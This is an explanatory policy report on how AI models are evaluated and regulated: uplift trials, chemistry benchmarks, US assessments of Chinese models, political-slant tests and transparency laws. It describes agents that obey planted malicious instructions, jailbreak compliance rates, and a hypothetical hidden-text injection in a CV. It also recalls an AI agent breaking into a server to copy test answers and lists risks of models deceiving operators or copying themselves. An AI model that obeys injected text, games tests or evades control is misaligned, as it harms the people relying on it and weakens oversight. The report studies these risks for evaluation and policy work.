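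Only four people in the language model group (5.2%) managed it, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so the trial found no uplift on its main measure. The language model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people somewhat or helped them a good deal.

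Skeptics of the danger can reasonably point out that people with access to the best chatbots of 2025 mostly failed. But so few people in either group finished that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Models have also improved considerably since the summer of 2025. The result is good evidence against very large uplift from the models tested, but it is only weak evidence about smaller effects or newer models.

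The trial also had no pass mark. A developer might use such a result to decide whether to add safeguards before release, and a government to decide whether to warn other agencies, but each would first have to say how much uplift is too much. The answer depends on the harm. Few people would mind if a model made novices twice as good at baking bread, but even a small increase in the number of people who could start an epidemic might be intolerable.

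The US institute's draft on measuring uplift, published in November 2026 as NIST SP 2400-801, is a step towards a common method. NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February. Whatever the final text recommends, anyone who measures uplift has to choose a baseline. Hong and colleagues compared the models with the internet. A tester could instead compare them with a person's unaided knowledge, which would make almost any chatbot look helpful, or with last year's models, which would make most new ones look harmless. Testers also have to decide who counts as a novice and whether to leave the model's safeguards on. Leaving them on shows what an ordinary customer could get from the product, while turning them off comes closer to showing what a thief could get from a stolen copy.

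A trial with laboratory benches and 153 volunteers is slow and expensive, so testers more often use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that can be reused on many models. In October 2026, the data and testing company Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it developed with the US institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, selected by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level training. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that an honest chemist and a poisoner could each have a reason to ask them, whereas most earlier benchmarks used openly harmful requests.

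Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. The models also rated how risky the questions were, and their ratings often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that this surprised her most. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

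DualChem thus measures both whether a model knows the answer and whether it will give it. An accuracy of 67% would please a chemist who wanted a research assistant but might alarm an official worried about nerve agents. Willingness to answer is equally hard to score. If honest chemists ask most of the dual-use questions, a model that refused them all would be safe in one sense but nearly useless.

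Sehwag said the aim was to find out how much uplift a novice can get, but DualChem can't show that by itself because it has no novices and no comparison group. A correct answer may only repeat a textbook, and an untrained reader may be unable to use it. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) summarises NIST's draft advice on benchmarks, which warns that automated tests work less well for evaluations with a person in the loop. DualChem is probably most useful as a cheap way to choose which models to test in a trial with novices and a comparison group.

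Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, presents the benchmark as a tool for the government, which would interpret the results and make any policy decisions. He also says that Scale could easily build similar tests in other fields, which may be true, though testing is part of Scale's business. Government staff chose chemistry as the first subject, so a decision about national security priorities determined what this "evaluation" tested. A civil rights agency with the same contract might have started with tenant screening.

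### Foreign-model assessments

The US institute's mandate also includes the separate task of evaluating other countries' models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks in one paragraph and assessments of "adversary" systems in others. The assessments cover what these systems can do, how widely people use them, and whether they contain hidden flaws or spread a foreign government's influence.

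The institute, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published its first major assessment in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. The tests used 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised the findings:

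- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks.
- One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average for similar performance.
- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker.
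- The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

Only some of these findings concern danger in the sense that Hong and colleagues studied. Others cover cost, which matters to a business, or the number of downloads, which matters to an official tracking China's influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick combined them when he announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

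It isn't obvious what a rival's model would have to do to pass, because officials can call it unreliable if it performs badly and a threat if it performs well. Both reactions can be reasonable, since a weak model may be a poor choice for a hospital and a strong one may help a foreign army. But a buyer and an intelligence analyst need different results from the report, and a single headline about "shortcomings and risks" doesn't separate those results.

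The choice of comparison models also affects how capable a model appears. Three months later, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* included a table of DeepSeek's scores beside those of newer and older rivals. Five of the table's eight benchmarks appear below. Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's and gpt-oss, are models whose files anyone can download and run.

| Benchmark | Best American model tested | gpt-oss (American, open-weight) | DeepSeek V3.1 |
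| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber: Cybench | 73.5% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| Cyber: CVE-Bench | 66.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Software: SWE-Bench Verified | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| Science: GPQA | 86.9% | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 72.9% | 77.6% |

DeepSeek V3.1 lost to the best American model on all eight benchmarks but beat gpt-oss on six. A company that could buy any model would care about the comparison with the best American model, but one that needed to run a model on its own computers would care more about the comparison with gpt-oss, which the headline findings left out.

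Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored open models, called the report a political hit piece. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the private benchmarks and that CAISI hadn't tested American models for American bias. He also objected that the report blurred the difference between using the company's own app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model at home, which doesn't require sending data anywhere. He pointed out that the report contained no evidence of hidden malicious code.

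CAISI tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models, not the company's online service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The tests therefore couldn't reveal what the company does with users' data. They found that an agent running on one of these models is easier to hijack, which is a problem for a firm wherever it runs the model.

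Hartford's complaint about private benchmarks is weaker. If a test is public, its questions and answers may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well by remembering them. Keeping the test private prevents this, but outsiders then have to trust the tester. He was also wrong to say that CAISI hadn't compared DeepSeek with any other open models, since gpt-oss was one of the four American systems.

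He has a better case on political bias. CAISI put the same questions to American models, but the questions concerned the Chinese government's talking points, so they couldn't have detected a slant towards the US government. The measure is also narrow because its results can depend on the language of the test. In a later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, NIST reported that the model's answers agreed on average with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. An American official who tested it only in English would have found it relatively uncensored.

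Later assessments were more transparent about their methods. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* explained that CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results. CAISI then used a method from school testing to combine the scores. The method assigns each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

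DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This means GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 had an even chance of solving. To express the gap in time, CAISI compared V4 with an American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which was about eight months older. DeepSeek had claimed to match models only two months old, using benchmarks it had chosen itself.

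V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model similar enough in performance and price to qualify for the comparison. CAISI published this result in DeepSeek's favour, which counts against Hartford's view that the assessments are simply propaganda. However, a comparison with one model is weak evidence about which country's AI is cheaper.

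What CAISI included in an "evaluation" also changed between two reports on Chinese models published within ten months of each other. In July 2026, it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capabilities, security and safeguards, but it had no section on Communist Party narratives or on how many people used the model.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It performed like GPT-5.2, a model six months older, overall and like Opus 4.6, a model four months older, in cyber tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, had put the gap at four to seven months, not counting several weaknesses that the benchmarks don't capture. The size of China's lag depends partly on which skills the tester counts. GLM-5.2 almost matched the best American models in school-level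 mathematics, but it scored 21.4% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, where Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious cyber purpose, even when testers used public jailbreaks, but it never refused the software-flaw tasks when testers stated no harmful intent. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but more often than American ones. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked, though attacks tailored to the model did better.

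In these tests, CAISI left on all the protections in the public versions of the American models, including separate filters that screen conversations. It added no such filters to the Chinese models, because someone who downloads a model gets none. This is a sensible way to measure the risk from each product as people receive it. But all the American models tested were closed and all the Chinese ones were open-weight, so the results can't separate the effect of country from the effect of openness. Hartford's complaint about missing open models was wrong about the DeepSeek report, but it fits this part of the GLM-5.2 report fairly well. As CAISI notes, people can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model they run themselves, wherever it was made.

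### Tests for political slant

President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke" AI sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The truth-seeking principle calls for factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The neutrality principle tells developers not to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model, unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order criticizes one model for changing the race or sex of historical figures, such as popes and America's Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them, and another for refusing to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other races.

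This is a different meaning of "bias" from the one in New York's law. A chatbot that lectures conservatives isn't selecting applicants, so it has no selection rates from which to calculate an impact ratio.

Sometimes a change that improves a model's result on one kind of evaluation makes it fail the other. Suppose an image generator draws nearly all doctors as white men. Its developer adds an instruction to vary the sex and race of the people in its pictures, and a fairness auditor records an improvement. A user then asks for the signing of the Declaration of Independence and gets several signatories who are Black women. The same instruction has made the model violate the truth-seeking principle. The developer could avoid this by applying the instruction only to imaginary people. But the order also lists "intersectionality" among the ideas that models shouldn't promote, while New York's auditors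 have to calculate ratios for what the city's rules call intersectional categories.

The order doesn't prescribe a test. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a memo explaining how agencies should apply it. An agency buying a language model must obtain documents from the vendor, including the rules for acceptable use, a description of the model and guidance for users. The vendor must also give users a way to report answers that seem to break the two principles. An agency can ask for more, such as the results of the vendor's own tests for bias. But the memo sets no common list of questions and no passing score, so an agency could comply largely by reading paperwork.

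The order defines the penalty more clearly than the test. Under the order, contracts should make a vendor pay to remove its model if the government cancels for non-compliance after giving the vendor time to fix the problem. An official could therefore end a contract over a standard that two competent testers might apply differently.

Developers have built tests that could fill the gap. In November 2025, Anthropic published one that pairs requests from opposite political sides, such as arguing for a Republican health policy and arguing for a Democratic one. A language model then grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether either is a refusal, and whether they acknowledge opposing views. On 1,350 such pairs, Anthropic scored two of its own models at 94% and 95% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97% and Meta's Llama 4 at 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used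 one of its own models as the main grader, so an agency would want someone else to repeat it before relying on the ranking.

Equal treatment is also an imperfect measure of compliance with the order. If one request in a pair rests on a false claim, a truthful model should correct that user and not the other, which could lower its score for even-handedness. A tester would have to decide which political claims are plainly false, and people who disagree about politics often disagree about that too. The order has no rule for ranking its two principles when they conflict.

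CAISI's test of Chinese models avoids some of this difficulty because the testers counted how often a model agreed with one government's talking points. A critic of "woke" AI could draw up a similar list of American activists' talking points, and a fairness researcher could do the same for the administration's. Either list would produce a score, but the score would depend heavily on who wrote the list. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation in federal procurement. Such an agreement could cover political slant, security or simple accuracy, and each would need its own test.

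### One model with four results

Suppose a company in a rival country releases an open-weight model called Heron. An American recruitment firm uses it to read CVs and choose which candidates to interview. Four teams then evaluate it.

| Evaluation | Heron's result | A reasonable verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias audit | Selects 46 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, an impact ratio of 0.92 | Passes the four-fifths rule |
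| Dangerous-capability evaluation | 9 of 80 novices finish a laboratory exercise with Heron, and 8 of 80 with the internet alone | No sign of large uplift |
| Foreign-model assessment | Attackers hijack it in half of their attempts, against one in twenty for American models | Fails on security |
| Test for political slant | Gives equally good help to both American parties in 95% of paired requests | Passes |

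Heron's maker can truthfully advertise that independent experts evaluated the model and that it passed three of four tests, while a rival can truthfully say that it failed a government security evaluation. Neither statement would help the recruitment firm much unless it knew which tests they referred to.

The failed test matters a great deal to this firm because a candidate could hide a line of white text in a CV telling Heron to recommend the applicant for interview, and Heron might well do so. The bias audit wouldn't have caught this if nobody in last year's pool had tried the trick. The audit's good ratio also wouldn't last if the trick later spread among applicants of one sex. The firm might reasonably ignore the uplift result, though, since none of its staff will ask Heron about viruses.

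According to Smith, NIST's draft advice on benchmarks recommends that evaluators first write down what they are trying to measure and how people will use the results. Heron's four teams would write four quite different statements, and the recruitment firm would need to read them before using the model on any more CVs.

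## Who must tell what to whom when a policy calls for "transparency"?

Two California AI laws, AB 2013 and SB 53, have "transparency" in their titles but require different disclosures. AB 2013 makes developers describe the data they used to train their systems. SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. A company could comply fully with either law without disclosing what the other requires.

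Anyone drafting a transparency rule must decide who discloses, what they disclose, to whom, and with what consequence. Suppose a company discovers that its chatbot gives worse medical advice in Spanish than in English. It could tell the patients, who could ask a doctor instead. It could tell the hospital that bought the chatbot, which could demand a fix, or a regulator, which could impose a fine. If it published the test results, journalists and rival firms could check them. A law that requires only one of these disclosures may not help the other audiences.

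| Duty | Who discloses | What | To whom | Penalty for failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Suppliers of AI systems and organisations that use them | That a person is dealing with AI, or with something AI made | The person concerned | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation; a summary of training content | Regulators and business customers; the public | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
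| California's AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | A summary of training datasets | The public | None in the act itself |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Safety plans and risk summaries; serious incidents | The public; a state office | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Much the same, plus who owns the company | The public; a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
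| EU rights to an explanation | The organisation that made a decision | The main reasons for it | The person affected | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover under data protection law |

### Notices

The simplest duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier of a chatbot to make this clear unless it is already obvious. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* says the article also covers synthetic content, emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and deepfakes. Suppliers must mark AI-generated output in a way that software can detect. A business that publishes a deepfake must label it, and a business that uses a system to read people's emotions must tell them that it is doing so.

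These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that the EU's AI Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged. The Omnibus did give suppliers with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking output, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* notes that the chatbot and deepfake duties had no such grace period, though the labelling rule is lighter for satire and art.

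The idea goes back at least to 2019, when the European Commission's expert group on AI said people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine. It comes mainly from the consumer-protection side of the fairness and accountability camp, but no camp has much reason to oppose it, because a chatbot's supplier can often comply by adding one line of text.

A user who reads "You are chatting with an AI assistant" doesn't learn whether the assistant's advice is accurate or whether it would treat men better than women. A provider whose model could help someone make a nerve agent can comply with Article 50 as easily as one whose model couldn't.

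### What the model learned from

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to inform three audiences. The developer must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the EU's AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and can't do. It must also publish a summary of its training content, using a Commission template that includes a list of the main websites it scraped.

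Only the summary is made public, and the Act's preamble says the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Catastrophic risk researchers would find the technical documentation more useful because it includes test results, but they can't normally see it. Developers who release an open-source model for free are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

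The Article 53 duties began in August 2025. Massa, Grech and Scicluna note that the Commission and its AI Office gained stronger enforcement powers a year later. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before the duties began into full compliance, according to ComplianceHub.

California's AB 2013 requires disclosure only to the public. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes its central requirement, a "high-level summary of the datasets" covering at least twelve topics, including whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies working to comply.

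Artists have an interest in such a law, although they don't fit neatly into any of the five camps. Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether xAI trained its chatbot, Grok, on her drawings. Popular AI (2026) says in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that a summary may give her a data source and collection period to check. But AB 2013 doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works, so she may still not find out.

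xAI sued to block the law in December 2025. Its complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), described training datasets as "valuable precisely because they are not public". CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted work as its own trade secret. Both points have some force. A company may have taken every item from someone else and still have a valuable secret in which items it chose. But a high-level summary would reveal only part of that choice.

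The law's defenders also describe its audience differently. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told the appeals court that the information helps consumers choose between AI products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that people need it as citizens as well as consumers. American judges generally allow more regulation of commercial speech than of other speech, so Bonta has a legal reason to talk about consumers, even if illustrators and citizens would also read the summaries.

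xAI has had little success so far. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's case, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. Ten days later they had not published a decision.

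### Plans and incidents

SB 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. The act, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53* (2025), creates one public and one confidential channel for disclosure.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it reduces the danger and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

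A smaller frontier developer has to publish much less. Its "transparency report" needs only basic product information: a web address, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use.

In the confidential channel, every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. California's public records law doesn't cover these reports. Starting in January 2027, the public gets an annual summary of incidents without the companies' names.

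The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three sponsors for SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. They don't all come from the catastrophic risk camp. Encode, for example, began as a youth campaign against the use of algorithms in bail decisions. But the act's duties deal almost entirely with catastrophic risk, which it limits to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The act doesn't require a developer to report that its model marks down women's CVs. Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*, an entry in a database of technology rules, nonetheless lists "Discrimination & Bias" among the law's concerns.

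SB 53 also leaves out some events that most people would call serious. If a spy steals a frontier model and nobody is hurt, the theft isn't a critical safety incident. The earlier example, in which an AI agent broke into a server to copy test answers, probably wouldn't count either, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

The act defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. Under the reporting rules, the theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Under the whistleblower rules, which use the term to determine which employees the law protects, a theft that leads only to property damage also counts.

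New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The frameworks and transparency reports the act requires are very close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each one. A court might treat New York's wording as a higher standard.

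New York's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement every two years, and a privately held company's statement must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. But New York's act has no counterpart to California's whistleblower protections.

Both states require smaller frontier developers to publish reports and disclose incidents, but their fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers. Neither state requires an official to approve a model before release.

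Congress may still override parts of these laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, outlined a revision that would let stronger state laws stand. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when Keith (2026) reported on a debate over federal preemption in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, head of the trade association CCIA, argued there for one national standard, saying that differing state rules cost small companies the most.

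A similar bill in Utah, the "AI Transparency Act", would have required safety plans and incident reports much like California's, and also plans for protecting children who use chatbots. In February the White House told Utah's state senators that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in their chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Yet the administration has imposed a transparency duty of its own through Trump's order on "woke" AI, which makes vendors disclose documents to federal agencies.

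### Facts and forecasts

LawAI, a legal research group, points out that when a government makes a company publish information about its products, it is regulating the company's speech. Transparency laws therefore have to satisfy the First Amendment, and some disclosure requirements are easier to defend than others.

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. But the judges found that a duty to report climate-related financial risks was probably unconstitutional, because companies would have to make predictive and subjective judgements.

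On that reasoning, AB 2013 looks fairly safe, because a summary of datasets, like an emissions figure, mostly consists of facts about what a company has done. SB 53 could be more vulnerable, since a catastrophic risk assessment is partly a forecast of what a model might do. The state could answer that SB 53 only makes a developer publish its own methods and findings, which are also facts, and that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The climate ruling was a preliminary 2–1 decision that other judges may review, so it is only weak evidence of what would happen to SB 53. But it suggests that the catastrophic risk camp's kind of transparency may be harder to defend in court than the kind illustrators want.

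### Reasons for a decision

The fairness and accountability camp and data protection campaigners have long pressed for people to have a right to know why an algorithm turned them down for a loan. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect them.

The EU's Court of Justice explained this phrase in 2025, in a case from Austria. A phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complex formula alone wouldn't be enough. It said that explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be.

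Article 86 of the AI Act also covers some decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system. It will probably have little effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. A narrower US rule from the 1970s requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

Even a good explanation covers only one decision. Suppose a bank tells a woman that it rejected her because she had changed jobs twice in a year. The reason may be accurate, but she can't learn from it that the bank's system rejects women twice as often as men, or that it treats a career break as a change of job. A bias audit could reveal the first problem but wouldn't explain her case. If nobody tells her that software was involved, she may not think to ask.

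Legislators can also offer transparency in place of stricter duties. On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a notice-based law to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Telling people about a system usually costs a company less than testing it, so the innovation camp has good reason to prefer this kind of transparency.

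### An index of openness

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have measured AI companies' transparency since 2023 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers searched for information on the other six with help from AI agents, and checked each item themselves.

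The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The three top companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad score but have little to gain from a very good one.

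Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use their models and what effects that has. Most published some evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't easily tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorized answers.

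The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, but changes in method make the trend hard to interpret. In 2024 the researchers started asking companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. In 2025 they revised the indicators and added companies. Without Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which they scored for the first time, the 2025 average would be about 46, so adding these companies explains less than half of the fall.

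Scores also fell at several companies that the index had covered before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31. Mistral lost 37 points, though it submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that companies stopped disclosing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it remained in the top three.

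The index reflects a particular answer to each of the four choices. A developer discloses to the public and gets a point if it discloses enough. A confidential incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services earns no points, and neither does a clear explanation to a rejected borrower. Security officials who think dangerous findings should go to the government, and campaigners who care most about individual decisions, would therefore need a different index.

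Training data and computing account for 29 of the 100 indicators, while risks and the measures against them account for ten. A company gets as much credit for disclosing its water use as for disclosing the thresholds at which it would consider a model too risky. A catastrophic risk researcher would probably give the thresholds more weight, while someone who lives beside a data centre might give more to water use.

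Earlier editions had separate indicators for unintended harms, such as bias, and for malicious uses. The 2025 edition merged them into one indicator for whether the company has disclosed the "risks considered when developing the model". The definition, as written, doesn't specify any risks, so a company that considered only bias and one that considered only bioweapons could both get the point.

### When disclosures conflict

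The index also gives a point for publishing the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat a company's risk tests. For a bias audit, this is good practice because sceptics can rerun the test. But if the test measures how much a model helps with nerve agents, the prompts could give an attacker a list of useful questions. Publishing a full test of a model's safeguards could also reveal which jailbreaks work. A fairness researcher and a biosecurity researcher can therefore disagree about publication even if both think companies are too secretive.

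As one remedy, California and New York let developers redact what they must to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This lets a developer withhold the nerve agent prompts, but it also gives the developer the first decision about what to hide. A company could call an embarrassing test result a trade secret, and a reader of the published version couldn't easily tell. Neither act's redaction clause gives officials an automatic right to see the original.

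New York's legislature had planned such a right. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the first version of the act would have given the public a redacted safety protocol and let the attorney general read the full one. This is tiered access, in which some audiences see more than others. The EU's Court of Justice adopted a version of it in the Austrian credit case. If a company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer can see.

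Tiered access reduces the danger from publication, but people outside the top tier have to trust those inside it. California's legislators justified keeping incident reports secret by saying that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That reason is strong while a flaw remains open but weakens once the developer fixes it, and the act sets no date for releasing the reports. Because few companies are large enough to train a frontier model, an annual summary that protects their identities may have to be vague. The US institute's unpublished reports on models raise the same problem of trust.

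Publication isn't enough either if the people harmed can't use what they find. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software could read every disclosure behind IBM's 95 points without learning why it rejected her. Defenders of public documents reply that journalists, lawyers and researchers can read them on her behalf. That works best when the documents are detailed and easy to compare, but it works badly with high-level summaries or with New York City's hiring audits, which few employers have published.

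Legislators could instead require several disclosures about the same system. The company with the Spanish-speaking patients would put a warning in Spanish on the screen, give the hospital the error rates and send the regulator the full test. The innovation camp could fairly object that this triples the paperwork, which would be harder for a small company to handle than for Google. But the same disclosure is unlikely to serve both the patient, who can't do much with an error rate, and the regulator, who can't do much with a warning on a screen.

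## What changed when the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute?

When ministers renamed the UK institute in February 2025, they removed bias from its remit and gave it a new team to study crime. Most of its other work continued, including research few people would call security, such as studies of chatbots that flatter their users. How much the renaming mattered depends largely on how much the institute had been working on bias.

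### The promise of 2023

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a team to test frontier models, and the investor Ian Hogarth stayed on as chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

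The announcement came with praise from people who wanted different things. Dario Amodei of Anthropic looked forward to independent evaluations "across the spectrum of risks". Brad Smith of Microsoft praised a testing capacity "for safety and security". Dom Hallas of the Startup Coalition, which lobbies for young companies, linked the institute to "safe scaling and AI adoption".

Ministers listed four areas for early evaluations in a longer policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

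- Dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, disinformation, or biological and chemical weapons.
- Societal impacts, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination.
- System safety and security, meaning how well a model's safeguards withstand attack.
- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

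They added that "both AI safety and security are in scope" and suggested that the institute might build tools to search training data for bias.

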